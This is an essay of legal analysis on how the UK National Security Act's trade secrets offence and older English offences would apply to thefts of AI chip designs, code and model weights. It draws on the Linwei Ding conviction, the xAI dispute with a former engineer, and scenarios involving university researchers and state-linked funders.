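In the Pontefract case, the security services were watching before the break-in. They are less likely to notice an engineer copying a file she opens every day, so an investigation may depend on her employer reporting it. If the employer spends three months deciding whether to call the police, her messages may have been deleted and the employer's access logs overwritten.

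## Real AI thefts tested against English law

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. Three years later he began copying confidential files to a personal account while making plans with technology companies in China. American prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets and, separately, with espionage for stealing them to benefit China's government. His case is a useful test of section 2 because the American espionage offence also requires a link to a foreign state, and a judge has ruled on the strength of the evidence for that link.

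### What Ding took from Google

The secrets fell into seven categories, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. None of the categories consisted of model weights or training recipes.

Ding copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to his own cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection. He uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, from May 2022 to the spring of 2023, by the prosecution's count (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). Prosecutors claimed that 105 of them were trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google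 Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent that winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to make software for managing large groups of AI chips. He gave 7% of it to an affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, in return for investment. In November he sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform, which included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

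The evidence about China's government comes from September to December 2023. Ding circulated slides that cited national policies on AI, and he applied to a talent scheme. The Shanghai municipal government sponsored the scheme, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In his application, he promised that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at an international level. A Zhisuan memo of 14 December set out plans to sell services to government agencies and universities.

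Google noticed a further upload in early December. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy. He did not mention the roughly one thousand files from the previous year. That month he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer and bought a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. He had asked a colleague to scan his entry badge while he was in China, so that he would seem to be at the office. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

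### The verdict and the judge's ruling

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) contained four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced them with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret.

Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The theft offence, section 1832, covers taking a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, knowing or intending that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years. The espionage offence, section 1831, requires the person to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a foreign agent. Its maximum sentence is 15 years.

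Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored him and that he had not disclosed anything. Judge Vince Chhabria refused. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that he read section 1831 as requiring neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and as covering strategic and reputational benefits as well as economic ones. But he warned prosecutors that the benefit had to go to China's government and "not solely China as a country".

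On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after about three hours. Over the next seven months Chhabria ruled on a series of challenges. He rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Eslinger, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*, 2026). He then upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

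On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, partly because of the timing of the evidence. Prosecutors had treated the uploads, which ended in spring 2023, as the thefts, but their evidence that Ding was interested in working with the Chinese state came from that autumn. They replied that he had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese government. Courthouse News reports that at a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did months later. He also did not accept that prosecutors had presented the December download to the jury as a separate theft.

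The other problem was Ding's intent. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to any official. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had developed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

Ding's incompetence may have helped him, because it is hard to prove that somebody followed an 18-month plan to help a government if he seems to have been improvising. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

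On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, although the espionage charges had failed, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities under a law aimed at foreigners who take part in or profit from significant thefts of American trade secrets.

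### The same engineer in London

Suppose Ding had worked for a British AI developer in London and acted three years later, so that section 2 was in force throughout. No court has considered such a case, so what follows applies the Act's wording to the American evidence.

#### The secret and the permission

The chip and software designs would almost certainly be trade secrets. Google rents its chips to customers, who can use them without seeing how they work. The designs also have obvious commercial value. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. The prosecution should still select a limited number of documents, as the American prosecutors did, because a jury cannot assess 14,000 pages.

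American prosecutors also had to prove that Google had taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The indictment lists guards, cameras, badge readers, staff training and software that monitored data transfers. The defence criticised these measures at trial. According to Bloomberg Government, it pointed out that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open the documents. Such wide access would not stop the designs from being trade secrets under English law, because section 2 does not depend on the measures the company actually took.

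Copying the text into notes and uploading the PDFs would both count as copying under section 2. Ding's job let him read much of this material, but his contract allowed him to use it only for Google's benefit. Uploading it to a personal cloud account was plainly not permitted.

Section 2 would also let the prosecution rely on what Ding ought to have known about his lack of permission, though it would hardly need to. He disguised the files, signed a false statement and had someone else scan his badge, which is good evidence that he knew. The lower standard would matter more for his colleagues at Zhisuan. If he had sent the designs to any who had read that the company only needed to replicate Google's platform, they ought to have realised that Google had not given permission. American prosecutors would have to prove that these colleagues knew the material was stolen. In either country, a state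 secrets charge against them would still need the foreign link.

#### The link to China's government

The prosecution could not show that Ding acted for a foreign power. No official asked for the files, paid for them or agreed to the theft. Ding had applied to a talent scheme for support, but the evidence did not show that the scheme had given him any before the FBI arrived.

The remaining question is whether Ding intended to benefit a foreign power. The intention must relate to the conduct charged, and during the original copying in 2022 and early 2023 Ding was apparently acting for himself and his companies. A charge based on that copying would therefore fail in London for much the same reason as it failed in San Francisco.

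The prosecution would have a stronger case if it charged Ding with retaining the secrets in the last weeks of the year. By then he had cited government policy to investors, applied to the Shanghai scheme and planned to sell to state bodies, and he still had the files. Keeping a trade secret for a new purpose can be an offence under section 2 even if the person had no such purpose when copying it. The American statute also covers possession of a stolen secret, and the indictment used that word, but every count ended on 17 April 2023. Ding was therefore acquitted partly because of how prosecutors framed their case.

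Better dates would not have removed the judge's other objection. The London prosecutor could argue that a person who sells a government a supercomputer benefits the government as well as himself. The Home Office says in its notes on the Act that someone can act for money and still intend to benefit a foreign power. Shanghai's government probably counts as a foreign power, given Hall's view that the Act covers regional bodies of the Chinese state.

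The defence would reply that Zhisuan had no government contract, and that a benefit to an official body was not virtually certain when Ding kept the files, because the company still had to build the system, find a state customer and deliver something that worked. Ding might also have kept the files mainly to attract private investors, and the promise to help "China" could refer to the country or its industry. Chhabria's distinction between China and its government does not bind an English court, but it fits the wording of section 32.

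On this evidence, the retention charge would be stronger than the American espionage counts but would still probably fail. A message offering the designs to a Shanghai official would change that, as would a ministry contract that depended on the designs.

Section 2 came into force on 20 December 2023, and the FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024. If he had done all this in London on the same dates, the prosecution could have relied only on what he did with the files in those two and a half weeks. That would have ruled out a charge based on the uploads but not the stronger one based on retention.

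#### Who would stop the case

US law allowed Chhabria to acquit Ding after the jury had convicted him. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that he called it a rare trial in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element. An English trial judge with the same doubts would have to act on them before the verdict. Under *R v Galbraith* (1981), the judge must decide at the end of the prosecution's evidence whether a properly directed jury could convict, and must stop the case if it could not. After a guilty verdict, only the Court of Appeal can quash the conviction.

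### Where the American law reaches further

Section 2 is easier for prosecutors on some points and harder on others. The comparison below covers both American offences.

| Point to prove | Economic Espionage Act | Section 2 | Easier for prosecutors in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The owner took reasonable measures | One would reasonably expect measures, whether or not they existed | UK |
| Lack of permission | The defendant knew | The defendant knew or ought reasonably to have known | UK |
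| Acting for a foreign state | Not enough without intention or knowledge of a benefit | Enough if the defendant knew or ought reasonably to have known it | UK |
| Benefit to a foreign state | Intention or knowledge | Intention | US |
| State-owned companies | Usually count as foreign instrumentalities | Not foreign powers in themselves | US |
| Theft for a private company | A separate offence with a 10-year maximum | Not an offence | US |

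How the law treats state-owned companies could decide a case. Under U.S. law, a foreign instrumentality includes any company or institution that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* described evidence that Ding meant to benefit two Chinese government-controlled entities by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. If those entities were companies, a British prosecutor would also have to show that the government was acting through them, or that Ding meant to benefit the government itself.

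The US Economic Espionage Act's broad definition of "foreign instrumentality" has not always led to convictions. American prosecutors charged the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, with trying to obtain DuPont's secret method of making a white pigment. The appeal court held that the term has a broader meaning in the Act than in the American law on state immunity, according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Liew* (2022). But the companies repeatedly disputed whether the court had authority over them. The Justice Department permanently dropped the charges in July 2026, 15 years after the case began, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

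The last row of the table probably matters most. When the espionage counts failed, Ding still had seven convictions for theft of trade secrets. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls what remained a "serious but ordinary" theft case. English law has no ordinary offence of stealing a trade secret. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, provisionally proposed a crime of misusing one, but Parliament never enacted it. If a London prosecutor failed to prove the foreign link, the section 2 charge would fail.

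### An engineer accused of taking secrets to a rival

Most accusations of theft between AI companies do not involve a state. In August 2025 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in California. Li had helped to train xAI's model Grok and had accepted a job at OpenAI. The company alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system shortly after selling about $7 million of xAI shares, and that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying.

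In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, to protect xAI while the dispute continued. She did not decide whether he was liable. xAI then sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees to obtain xAI's secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because, in her view, it described what xAI's former employees did but alleged no facts showing that OpenAI itself had improperly acquired or used the secrets. She allowed xAI to file a new version.

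If Li had worked in London, the files might well have been trade secrets, and copying them to a personal system would almost certainly have been unauthorised. Section 2 would still not apply, however large his employer's loss, because OpenAI is a private company and nothing suggests that Li intended to benefit a government.

Prosecutors would have to fall back on older offences, none of which Parliament wrote with trade secrets in mind.

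#### Why copying is not theft

In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an engineering student at Liverpool University got hold of the proof of an upcoming exam paper. He meant to return it after reading it, so prosecutors charged him with stealing the confidential information on it rather than the paper itself. The High Court held that this information was not "intangible property" under the Theft Act 1968, so he could not steal it.

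The same reasoning applies to a training recipe. A prosecutor might try to distinguish model weights, which are more like a manufactured product than a set of exam questions. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that some digital things can be property even though they fit neither of the traditional categories of personal property. But the Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, had in mind assets such as crypto-tokens, which one person cannot hold without excluding others. A weights file is different because someone can copy it and leave the original where it was.

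Theft also requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently, and a laboratory still has its weights after someone copies them. If Li or Ding had taken a company drive and meant to keep it, he would have stolen the drive. The maximum sentence for theft is seven years, but a court would be sentencing him for the loss of an object worth perhaps £100, unless it took into account the wider harm to the company.

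#### Using a computer without permission

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. A hacker plainly commits this offence, as does an employee who borrows a colleague's password. It is less clear whether an engineer who uses her own login commits it.

In *DPP v Bignell* (1998), two police officers had details of cars looked up on the police computer for private reasons. The High Court held that they had not committed the offence, because the police were entitled to access that information and a bad purpose did not change this. Ding would have a good defence on that approach, since his job allowed him to open most of what he took.

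The House of Lords criticised part of that reasoning in its 1999 decision about the American Express employee, and pointed out that permission to view data may not include permission to copy it. This matters for AI theft because the Act's definition of access includes copying data to another storage medium. A prosecutor could concede that Ding was allowed to read the designs and charge him only with moving them to his own account, which Google's rules forbade. The case would then depend on how clear those rules were, because this Act requires actual knowledge. An engineer who should have read the policy but did not would have a defence that she might not have under section 2.

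The maximum rises to five years if the person gets the unauthorised access in order to commit a further serious offence, such as fraud, or to help somebody else commit one. If Li had copied xAI's files in London to commit fraud with them, prosecutors could charge him with this version of the offence.

#### Fraud by abuse of position

The best criminal charge in a purely commercial case is probably fraud by abuse of position, under section 4 of the Fraud Act 2006, which carries a maximum sentence of 10 years. The prosecution must prove that the defendant held a position in which they were expected to safeguard another person's financial interests, or not to act against them. It must also prove that the defendant dishonestly abused that position, intending to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. The gain or loss does not have to occur.

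The government's notes on the Fraud Act give the example of a software company employee who uses his position to clone its products and sell them. An engineer who copies weights to sell is in almost exactly that situation. More junior staff might argue that nobody had trusted them with the company's financial interests, but that argument would be difficult for someone who could open its most valuable files.

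This offence can also apply to insiders who were authorised to handle the material. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, received the company's payroll data to pass to its external auditors. He kept a copy and posted the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online out of a grudge against the company. In 2015 a court sentenced him to eight years in prison for fraud, computer misuse and data protection offences.

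*Oxford v Moss* complicates matters even here. The Fraud Act limits gain and loss to "money or other property", so if a recipe is not property, acquiring it is not itself a gain, and the prosecution has to identify another gain or a loss. For Ding, that would be the investment he raised for Zhisuan by promising to reproduce Google's system. In a case like Li's, prosecutors might point to the new salary, but a company can pay an engineer well for skill alone. They would probably find it easier to prove that he knowingly and intentionally exposed his old employer to a loss of customers or of its technical lead.

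The hardest defendant to convict would be an idealist who publishes a recipe and expects no reward. She may honestly believe that her employer will lose nothing by it. Timing also matters, because section 4 of the Fraud Act 2006 applies to a person who "occupies" a position of trust. An employee who copies files before resigning fits that wording, but a former employee who decides to use an old file a year later may not.

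A fraud prosecution does not need the Attorney General's consent. The laboratory could bring a private prosecution itself, although the Crown Prosecution Service can take over the case and stop it.

#### Suing instead

A laboratory in xAI's position would normally start with a civil claim. For breach of confidence under *Coco v A N Clark* (1969), it must show that the information was confidential, that the engineer received it under a duty to keep it confidential, and that he used or disclosed it without permission. A court can also act before any disclosure if there is a real risk of one. The laboratory does not need to prove a foreign link, dishonesty or intention to cause loss, and it need prove its case only on the balance of probabilities.

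The main attraction of a civil claim is speed. Within days a court can order the engineer not to use the files and to hand over his devices. In an extreme case it can order him to let the laboratory's lawyers search his home. Disobeying such an order is contempt of court, punishable by up to two years in prison. This is the only way he could be imprisoned through the civil claim itself.

English employers can also rely on agreements not to work for a competitor. California law makes most of these void, so xAI had to base its case on the files. An English court will enforce a reasonable restriction, which might keep an engineer from joining a rival for six months without any proof that he had taken anything. That delay can be worth more than damages in a field where methods quickly go out of date. The restriction doesn't help against an engineer who has already sent the recipe abroad and moved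 there himself.

The possible punishments for an engineer who takes secrets to a private rival are therefore well below the 14 years available under section 2:

| Charge or claim | Main difficulty when an insider copies AI secrets | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Information is not property, and the owner keeps its copy | 7 years |
| Unauthorised computer access | The engineer may have had permission to open the files | 2 years |
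| Unauthorised access to commit a further offence | As above, plus proof of the intended offence | 5 years |
| Fraud by abuse of position | Intended gain or loss of money or property | 10 years |
| Breach of confidence | A civil claim, which depends on finding the files and the defendant | None, but 2 years for disobeying a court order |

### A heavier sentence for a state link

Prosecutors who can prove an ordinary offence can still ask the judge to take a foreign state's involvement into account. Section 19 of the National Security Act added section 69A to the Sentencing Code for England and Wales. Under section 69A, if the foreign power condition is met in relation to the conduct that made up the offence, the judge must treat this as making the offence more serious and say so in open court.

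If the defendant disputes the link, the judge decides the point without the jury, after hearing evidence if necessary, and must be sure of the link before increasing the sentence. If the judge is not sure, the conviction for fraud or computer misuse stands and the defendant receives the ordinary sentence.

The Act does not fix the size of the increase. Under the Sentencing Council's fraud guideline, the starting point for a highly culpable offender who causes a loss of about £1 million is seven years, with a usual range of five to eight. A proven link to a foreign state could raise the sentence towards the 10-year maximum for fraud. For simple unauthorised access, the maximum is two years, even with a proven link to a foreign state. The value of the stolen material could be disputed as much as the link, because the laboratory still has its files and may not have lost any customers.

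If a case like Ding's arose in London, the prosecution could charge both fraud and the section 2 offence, so that its case did not depend entirely on what he intended for China's government. It would have to choose the dates in the fraud charge carefully. If the charge covered only the uploads, the judge would have to consider his intention at that time, and the same gap in the evidence would prevent the increase. If it also covered his approaches to investors in November 2023, when Google still employed him, the judge could consider the later evidence too. The judge would then have to decide whether hoping to sell to a government is the same as intending to benefit it.

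## Open and academic AI research

Unlike Google and xAI, which wanted to keep their methods from competitors, most university AI groups post their papers, code and often weights online for anyone to use. A foreign ministry can download all of it without committing the trade secrets offence, because section 2 protects only material that people in the field do not already have. Hall writes that academics are "hard-wired to cooperate" and depend on open publication for success, so what they publish is "not the stuff of trade secrets".

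The Act is harder to apply to work that a research group has not yet published. No court has applied section 2 to university research, so the conclusions below are inferences from the Act's wording unless they come from a named source.

### When unpublished work is a trade secret

A draft that fifteen colleagues have read normally passes the secrecy test because its contents are still unknown to others in the field. Anything the group discloses in a preprint or a public code repository fails the test.

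The more common obstacle is section 2's requirement that the information have industrial, economic or commercial value. Academics usually guard a draft because a rival might publish first and get the credit, and perhaps a grant. Credit is not one of the kinds of value that section 2 lists. For example, a proof of why a training method works could make someone's career but be worth nothing to a company.

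A method that halves the cost of training has commercial value. But if the group plans to give it away next month, disclosing it early causes little loss. The prosecution's case would be stronger if the university planned to license or patent the method. In Britain, publishing an invention before applying usually rules out a patent, so a leak could cost the university money. The UK government's *Defence research security* lists software and source code among the academic assets that ministers can protect under investment law. This supports the view that university code can be valuable, but does not show that any particular code is.

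The last test is whether one would reasonably expect measures to keep the material from others in the field. Suppose two groups at the same university share drafts and code freely among their own members. The first group posts its code online every Friday, so nobody would expect it to keep the code it hasn't yet posted secret. The second releases nothing until a paper is accepted, and its industrial sponsor reads each draft first. One would expect the second group to protect its code, even if a careless member left the folder open to the whole department.

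Section 1, on protected information, applies to fewer university projects. It most clearly applies to those for the Ministry of Defence, whose contracts restrict access to protect the country's safety. According to *Defence research security*, the Official Secrets Act 1989 also applies to academics who work for the ministry. A civilian group could also hold protected information if, for example, it found a way to make a public model plan attacks on British hospitals and withheld the details to prevent such attacks.

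Publication is a less certain answer to a section 1 charge, because that section does not depend on whether the information is already known in the field. If a group published the attack method, a prosecutor could still argue that any sensible person would have restricted it. The defence would reply that nobody can reasonably expect a deliberately published paper to be restricted. The defence is probably right about ordinary research, and the prosecution would also have to prove a purpose prejudicial to the UK.

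### Who can consent in a research group

A company normally decides who may have its secrets, but in a university group, who makes that decision can differ from one member to the next.

*Implementation*, a set of scenarios from the UK government's National Protective Security Authority, says universities usually own their employees' research, but acknowledges that research associates may think the work is theirs alone. Doctoral students are usually not employees, so they tend to own what they invent unless they have signed it over, which universities often require when a company or outside funder is involved.

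Section 2 depends on who is entitled to decide whether the act may be done, and that person is not always the owner. A university may own a professor's code but let her choose when to publish it and whom to work with. A supervisor can usually let a student show a draft to another group. Neither the professor nor the supervisor can waive a sponsor's contractual right to approve disclosure. If several people developed a method together and agreed to keep it private until publication, one of them probably cannot release it alone.

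These informal habits also affect what a researcher ought to know. If everyone in the group emails drafts to friends abroad and the supervisor has never objected, a student who does the same has little reason to think she needs permission.

### State universities as foreign powers

Section 32's definition of a "foreign power" includes "an agency or authority" of a foreign government but does not say whether a state university is one. The nearest official answer is in the Home Office's *Sector-specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)* (2025), which covers another part of the Act but uses the same definition. It says state-owned universities, laboratories and institutes are not foreign powers "merely by virtue of this ownership".

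Its examples follow this approach. In one, a government owns every university in the country, but the universities run themselves day to day. A British university that sets up an exchange programme with one of them does not have to register. In another, a university that a foreign government controls pays a British institute for a specific climate project. Again there is no need to register, because nothing suggests that the government was involved in the grant.

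Those examples are about registration and depend partly on which bodies ministers have listed, so they do not decide a section 2 case. They do suggest that the Home Office looks for the foreign government's own involvement in the project. The University of Cambridge is more cautious. Its May 2024 staff briefing, *Advice for working with partners outside the UK*, warns that some foreign universities are under their government's direct control and "may also be subject to the foreign power test".

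The two documents are compatible if "agency or authority" means a body that carries out the government's own functions. Teaching students and choosing research topics are public services, but not government functions in that sense. China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, would almost certainly count as such a body. An ordinary civilian university probably would not, so in most cases, as in Ruth's, the prosecution would have to show that a government was behind the particular project.

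### A doctoral student takes a method home

A student at a British university helps develop a way to train language models using half the usual memory. Before anyone publishes it, she graduates and takes the code to a job at a state university in her home country.

Any developer would like to have the method, and it is secret if the group has discussed it only at its own meetings. Whether it is a trade secret then depends on the group's plans. It almost certainly is if a sponsor was going to use it in a product, but probably isn't if the group was going to post the code within weeks.

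A student who devises a method alone and has signed no agreement about it is probably entitled to do what she likes with it, as a lone inventor would be. She could give it to a foreign government ministry without committing the section 2 offence, even if it was worth millions. This may be the largest gap in the Act's protection of university work, and it arises because the law recognises the student's own rights.

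Few methods have a single inventor. If two researchers employed by the university wrote half of a doctoral student's code, she needs the university's consent to take their part. Her supervisor may have given that consent by telling her to keep a copy for her next job. If a company paid for her doctorate under an agreement that restricts disclosure, the supervisor's permission is not enough, and she would very likely know that.

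A researcher's job in a civilian department does not by itself establish the foreign link, but the link is established if she knows that a ministry commissioned her new project and expects to receive the code.

A scholarship from her home government adds little legal risk, because it pays for a degree and section 31 requires assistance for the purpose of the conduct in question. The progress reports that such scholarships often require are a more serious risk. The Home Office exempts these reports from registration, but the exemption does not permit her to disclose someone else's secret. If she explained the sponsor's unpublished method in a report to the ministry, she would be giving it directly to a foreign power.

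#### The researcher who did not come back

A scenario from the National Protective Security Authority describes a similar case. W, a postdoctoral researcher in photonics, travels home on university business, and the authoritarian government there tells W not to return to Britain. Two weeks later, the university finds that someone has used W's login to download large amounts of sensitive research data to an overseas server. W turns out to be working with that country's military on similar research.

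The authority says W may have acted under duress, cooperated willingly, passed on the data naively, or been the victim of a cyber attack. It says the National Security Act "could be relevant".

If W cooperated willingly, the case would be strong. The university owned the data, a military is part of a government, and the download came soon after officials had intervened, though some of the data would still have to qualify as a trade secret. If hackers had stolen the login, W would have done nothing, although the logs would look the same. Duress is a defence in English law only if someone threatens death or serious injury, so a threat to end W's career would not be enough. The university might never learn which explanation was true, because W and most of the evidence are abroad.

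### A professor shares early results with a co-author

A British professor sends a colleague at a foreign state university the results of forty training runs, three months before the two of them publish a joint paper. The results are secret for now. They might save a company some experiments, so they could have commercial value, but the professor can hardly be expected to guard them closely when she is about to publish them.

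The prosecution would in any case fail because the university has consented to the sharing. Universities employ professors on the understanding that they will work with people elsewhere, and sharing results with a co-author is part of writing the paper. The university's consent still applies if the foreign government is paying for the project, although that funding could satisfy the foreign power condition.

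That changes when some of the material belongs to someone else. Suppose a chip company lent the professor an unreleased processor under a confidentiality agreement, and the results show how fast it is. Only the company can consent to that disclosure, so the professor should send the accuracy figures without the timings. The University of Cambridge warns staff about projects like this, in which researchers agree in advance to limits on publication.

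The National Protective Security Authority gives an example involving AI. G, a researcher funded by a UK police force, is using AI to look for crime and terrorism in CCTV footage. G agrees to share data with a professor abroad and uploads it, including bulk personal data from the police, to the foreign university's new platform. A newspaper then alleges that the university has supplied its country's police with AI technology from the collaboration to surveil a minority. G tries to remove the data but finds that the university has blocked access.

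For this case, the authority discusses data protection, investment law and export controls, but not the 2023 Act. Section 2 would be a poor fit. The police force was entitled to decide who saw its data, so G probably lacked consent, but footage that the police would never sell may have no commercial value. Section 1 fits slightly better if the force restricted the footage to protect the public from terrorism. But G wanted to improve the research, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that G ought to have seen that aim as prejudicial to the UK.

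### A visitor copies checkpoints before an open release

A British group is training a model and has announced that it will release the weights in June. In April, a visiting researcher from a foreign government laboratory copies the checkpoints to his own drive.

Whether the checkpoints are trade secrets depends largely on what the group plans to release. If it plans to publish every checkpoint, as some open projects do, the visitor has obtained them two months early and the group has lost almost nothing of commercial value. If it plans to publish only the final weights, the earlier checkpoints will stay secret after June. They could help a competitor see how the training progressed and where it went wrong, so they are much more likely to be trade secrets.

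Delaying a model's release has commercial value if a company has paid for two months of exclusive use, but not if the research group is only waiting for a conference. A group that delays release for safety tests would be expected to protect the model in the meantime, but safety is not commercial value, so safety testing alone does not satisfy section 2.

Permission to use the group's computers does not include permission to take the checkpoints home. The head of the group could probably give that permission, unless several universities trained the model together and agreed to make such decisions jointly. Without permission, the visitor's best argument would be that nobody had told him the checkpoints were off limits and that the group had promised to release the model publicly.

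The foreign link is easier to prove here than in the other two cases because he works for a government laboratory, which is probably an agency of its government. The prosecution must still show that he copied the files for the laboratory or to benefit his government, rather than for a paper of his own. He probably committed the offence if he copied checkpoints that the group meant to keep private and his laboratory had asked for them, but probably not if he copied only what the group was about to publish.

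### What universities tell their staff

In a briefing for researchers, the University of Cambridge says most outside collaborations will not raise any issue under the Act. It says the Act creates no new requirements for researchers but makes the possible consequences of mishandling information much more serious. It advises them to find out whether their work includes protected information, check for export controls and confidentiality terms, and consider whether a partner acts for a government. The individual has final responsibility for whether a collaboration goes ahead.

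The briefing is useful, but parts of it are inaccurate. It says a trade secret must have value "to the UK", which section 2 does not require. It says novel research could be a trade secret if it is subject to protective measures, although a few lines earlier it correctly says that measures need not exist. It omits "retaining" from the ways to commit the trade secrets offence, although keeping an old file is the easiest way for a departing researcher to commit it. It also applies the foreign power condition to all three espionage offences, but the offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service does not require it.

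Much of the wider advice comes from Trusted Research, a national campaign by the National Protective Security Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre (University of Cambridge, *Trusted research*). The campaign uses scenarios to advise universities to remove access as soon as someone leaves, to consider suspending it when an employee stops responding, and to make clear in contracts who owns research. The Russell Group (2024), which represents 24 large research universities, says its members have introduced stricter checks on partners and more training. Members now typically ask staff to take "burner" laptops and phones to high-risk countries.

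These measures would prevent some thefts and help prove others. A researcher who had attended the training and signed a clear contract would struggle to claim she had no reason to know the rules. However, the guidance cannot turn work that a group gives away into a trade secret.

Official warnings became more frequent in 2026. Donaldson (2026), in *MI5 issues major warning to British universities over threat from China*, reports that the heads of MI5 and the National Cyber Security Centre briefed leaders of more than 70 universities in February. According to Research Information's *UK issues guidance to counter foreign interference risks in higher education*, the Department for Education published guidance the same day on foreign interference, meaning state attempts to interfere in university activities in "deceptive, corrupt, or coercive" ways. The guidance deals more with censorship and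 pressure on academics than with stolen research.

### The MI5 alert on Chinese research funding

On 30 September 2026, MI5 published the warning with the most direct legal effect, an "Espionage Alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). MI5 said the institute had very strong ties to China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service, and existed mainly to fund research that improved the ministry's ability to spy, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to its projects, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity and ways of hiding messages.

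MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith, but said anyone who continued would now risk prosecution under the Act. The security minister told universities to "end all arrangements" with the institute, according to the Associated Press' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026). China's embassy called the allegations "purely fabricated".

Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points to section 3, which covers helping a foreign intelligence service and does not depend on trade secrets. Wonkhe argues that because the alert is public, anyone doing research with the institute's support ought now to know about the link.

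The test depends on what the person knew. An academic who has read her vice-chancellor's email about the institute and keeps taking its money has very little defence on this point, but one whose Chinese co-author receives the money through two other bodies may not know that the institute is involved. MI5 noted that the institute's name sometimes appears in English as the China Academy of General Technology, which makes an innocent mistake more likely. Wonkhe adds that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations and that the original source of a partner's funding is very hard to trace.

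The prosecution would also have to prove that the research was likely to help with the ministry's UK-related activities. This would be much easier to prove for a commissioned tool for hiding messages than for a general paper on image recognition. Even so, an academic could commit this offence through work she intended to publish in full.

### Vetting and registration

The Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires certain foreign students and researchers to get Foreign Office clearance before they begin postgraduate study or research in sensitive technical fields. The Russell Group says the scheme aims to prevent work that helps foreign militaries. It controls who joins a project but doesn't restrict what they take with them when they leave. British students do not need clearance, although they can copy a training method just as easily.

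The enhanced tier of the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme requires people to register arrangements in which a foreign government specified by ministers directs them to carry out activities in the UK. When the scheme opened in July 2025, this tier covered Russia and Iran but not China. In one Home Office example, a university must register a specified government's grant for a particular project on AI in healthcare, but would not have to register a donation for medical research in general. The scheme's purpose is transparency, and registration does not require approval. The public register leaves out arrangements that involve only research. The maximum sentence for breaking the rules is five years.

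This scheme fills a small part of the gap. Sending information from the UK can be a registrable activity. A student who sent her own method home on the orders of a specified government could therefore commit an offence by not registering, even though she was free to disclose the method. But the scheme does not apply to someone who acts on her own initiative. It also does not normally apply to a project with a state university, unless ministers have listed that university or a specified government is directing the work.

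### The complaint that open research is unprotected

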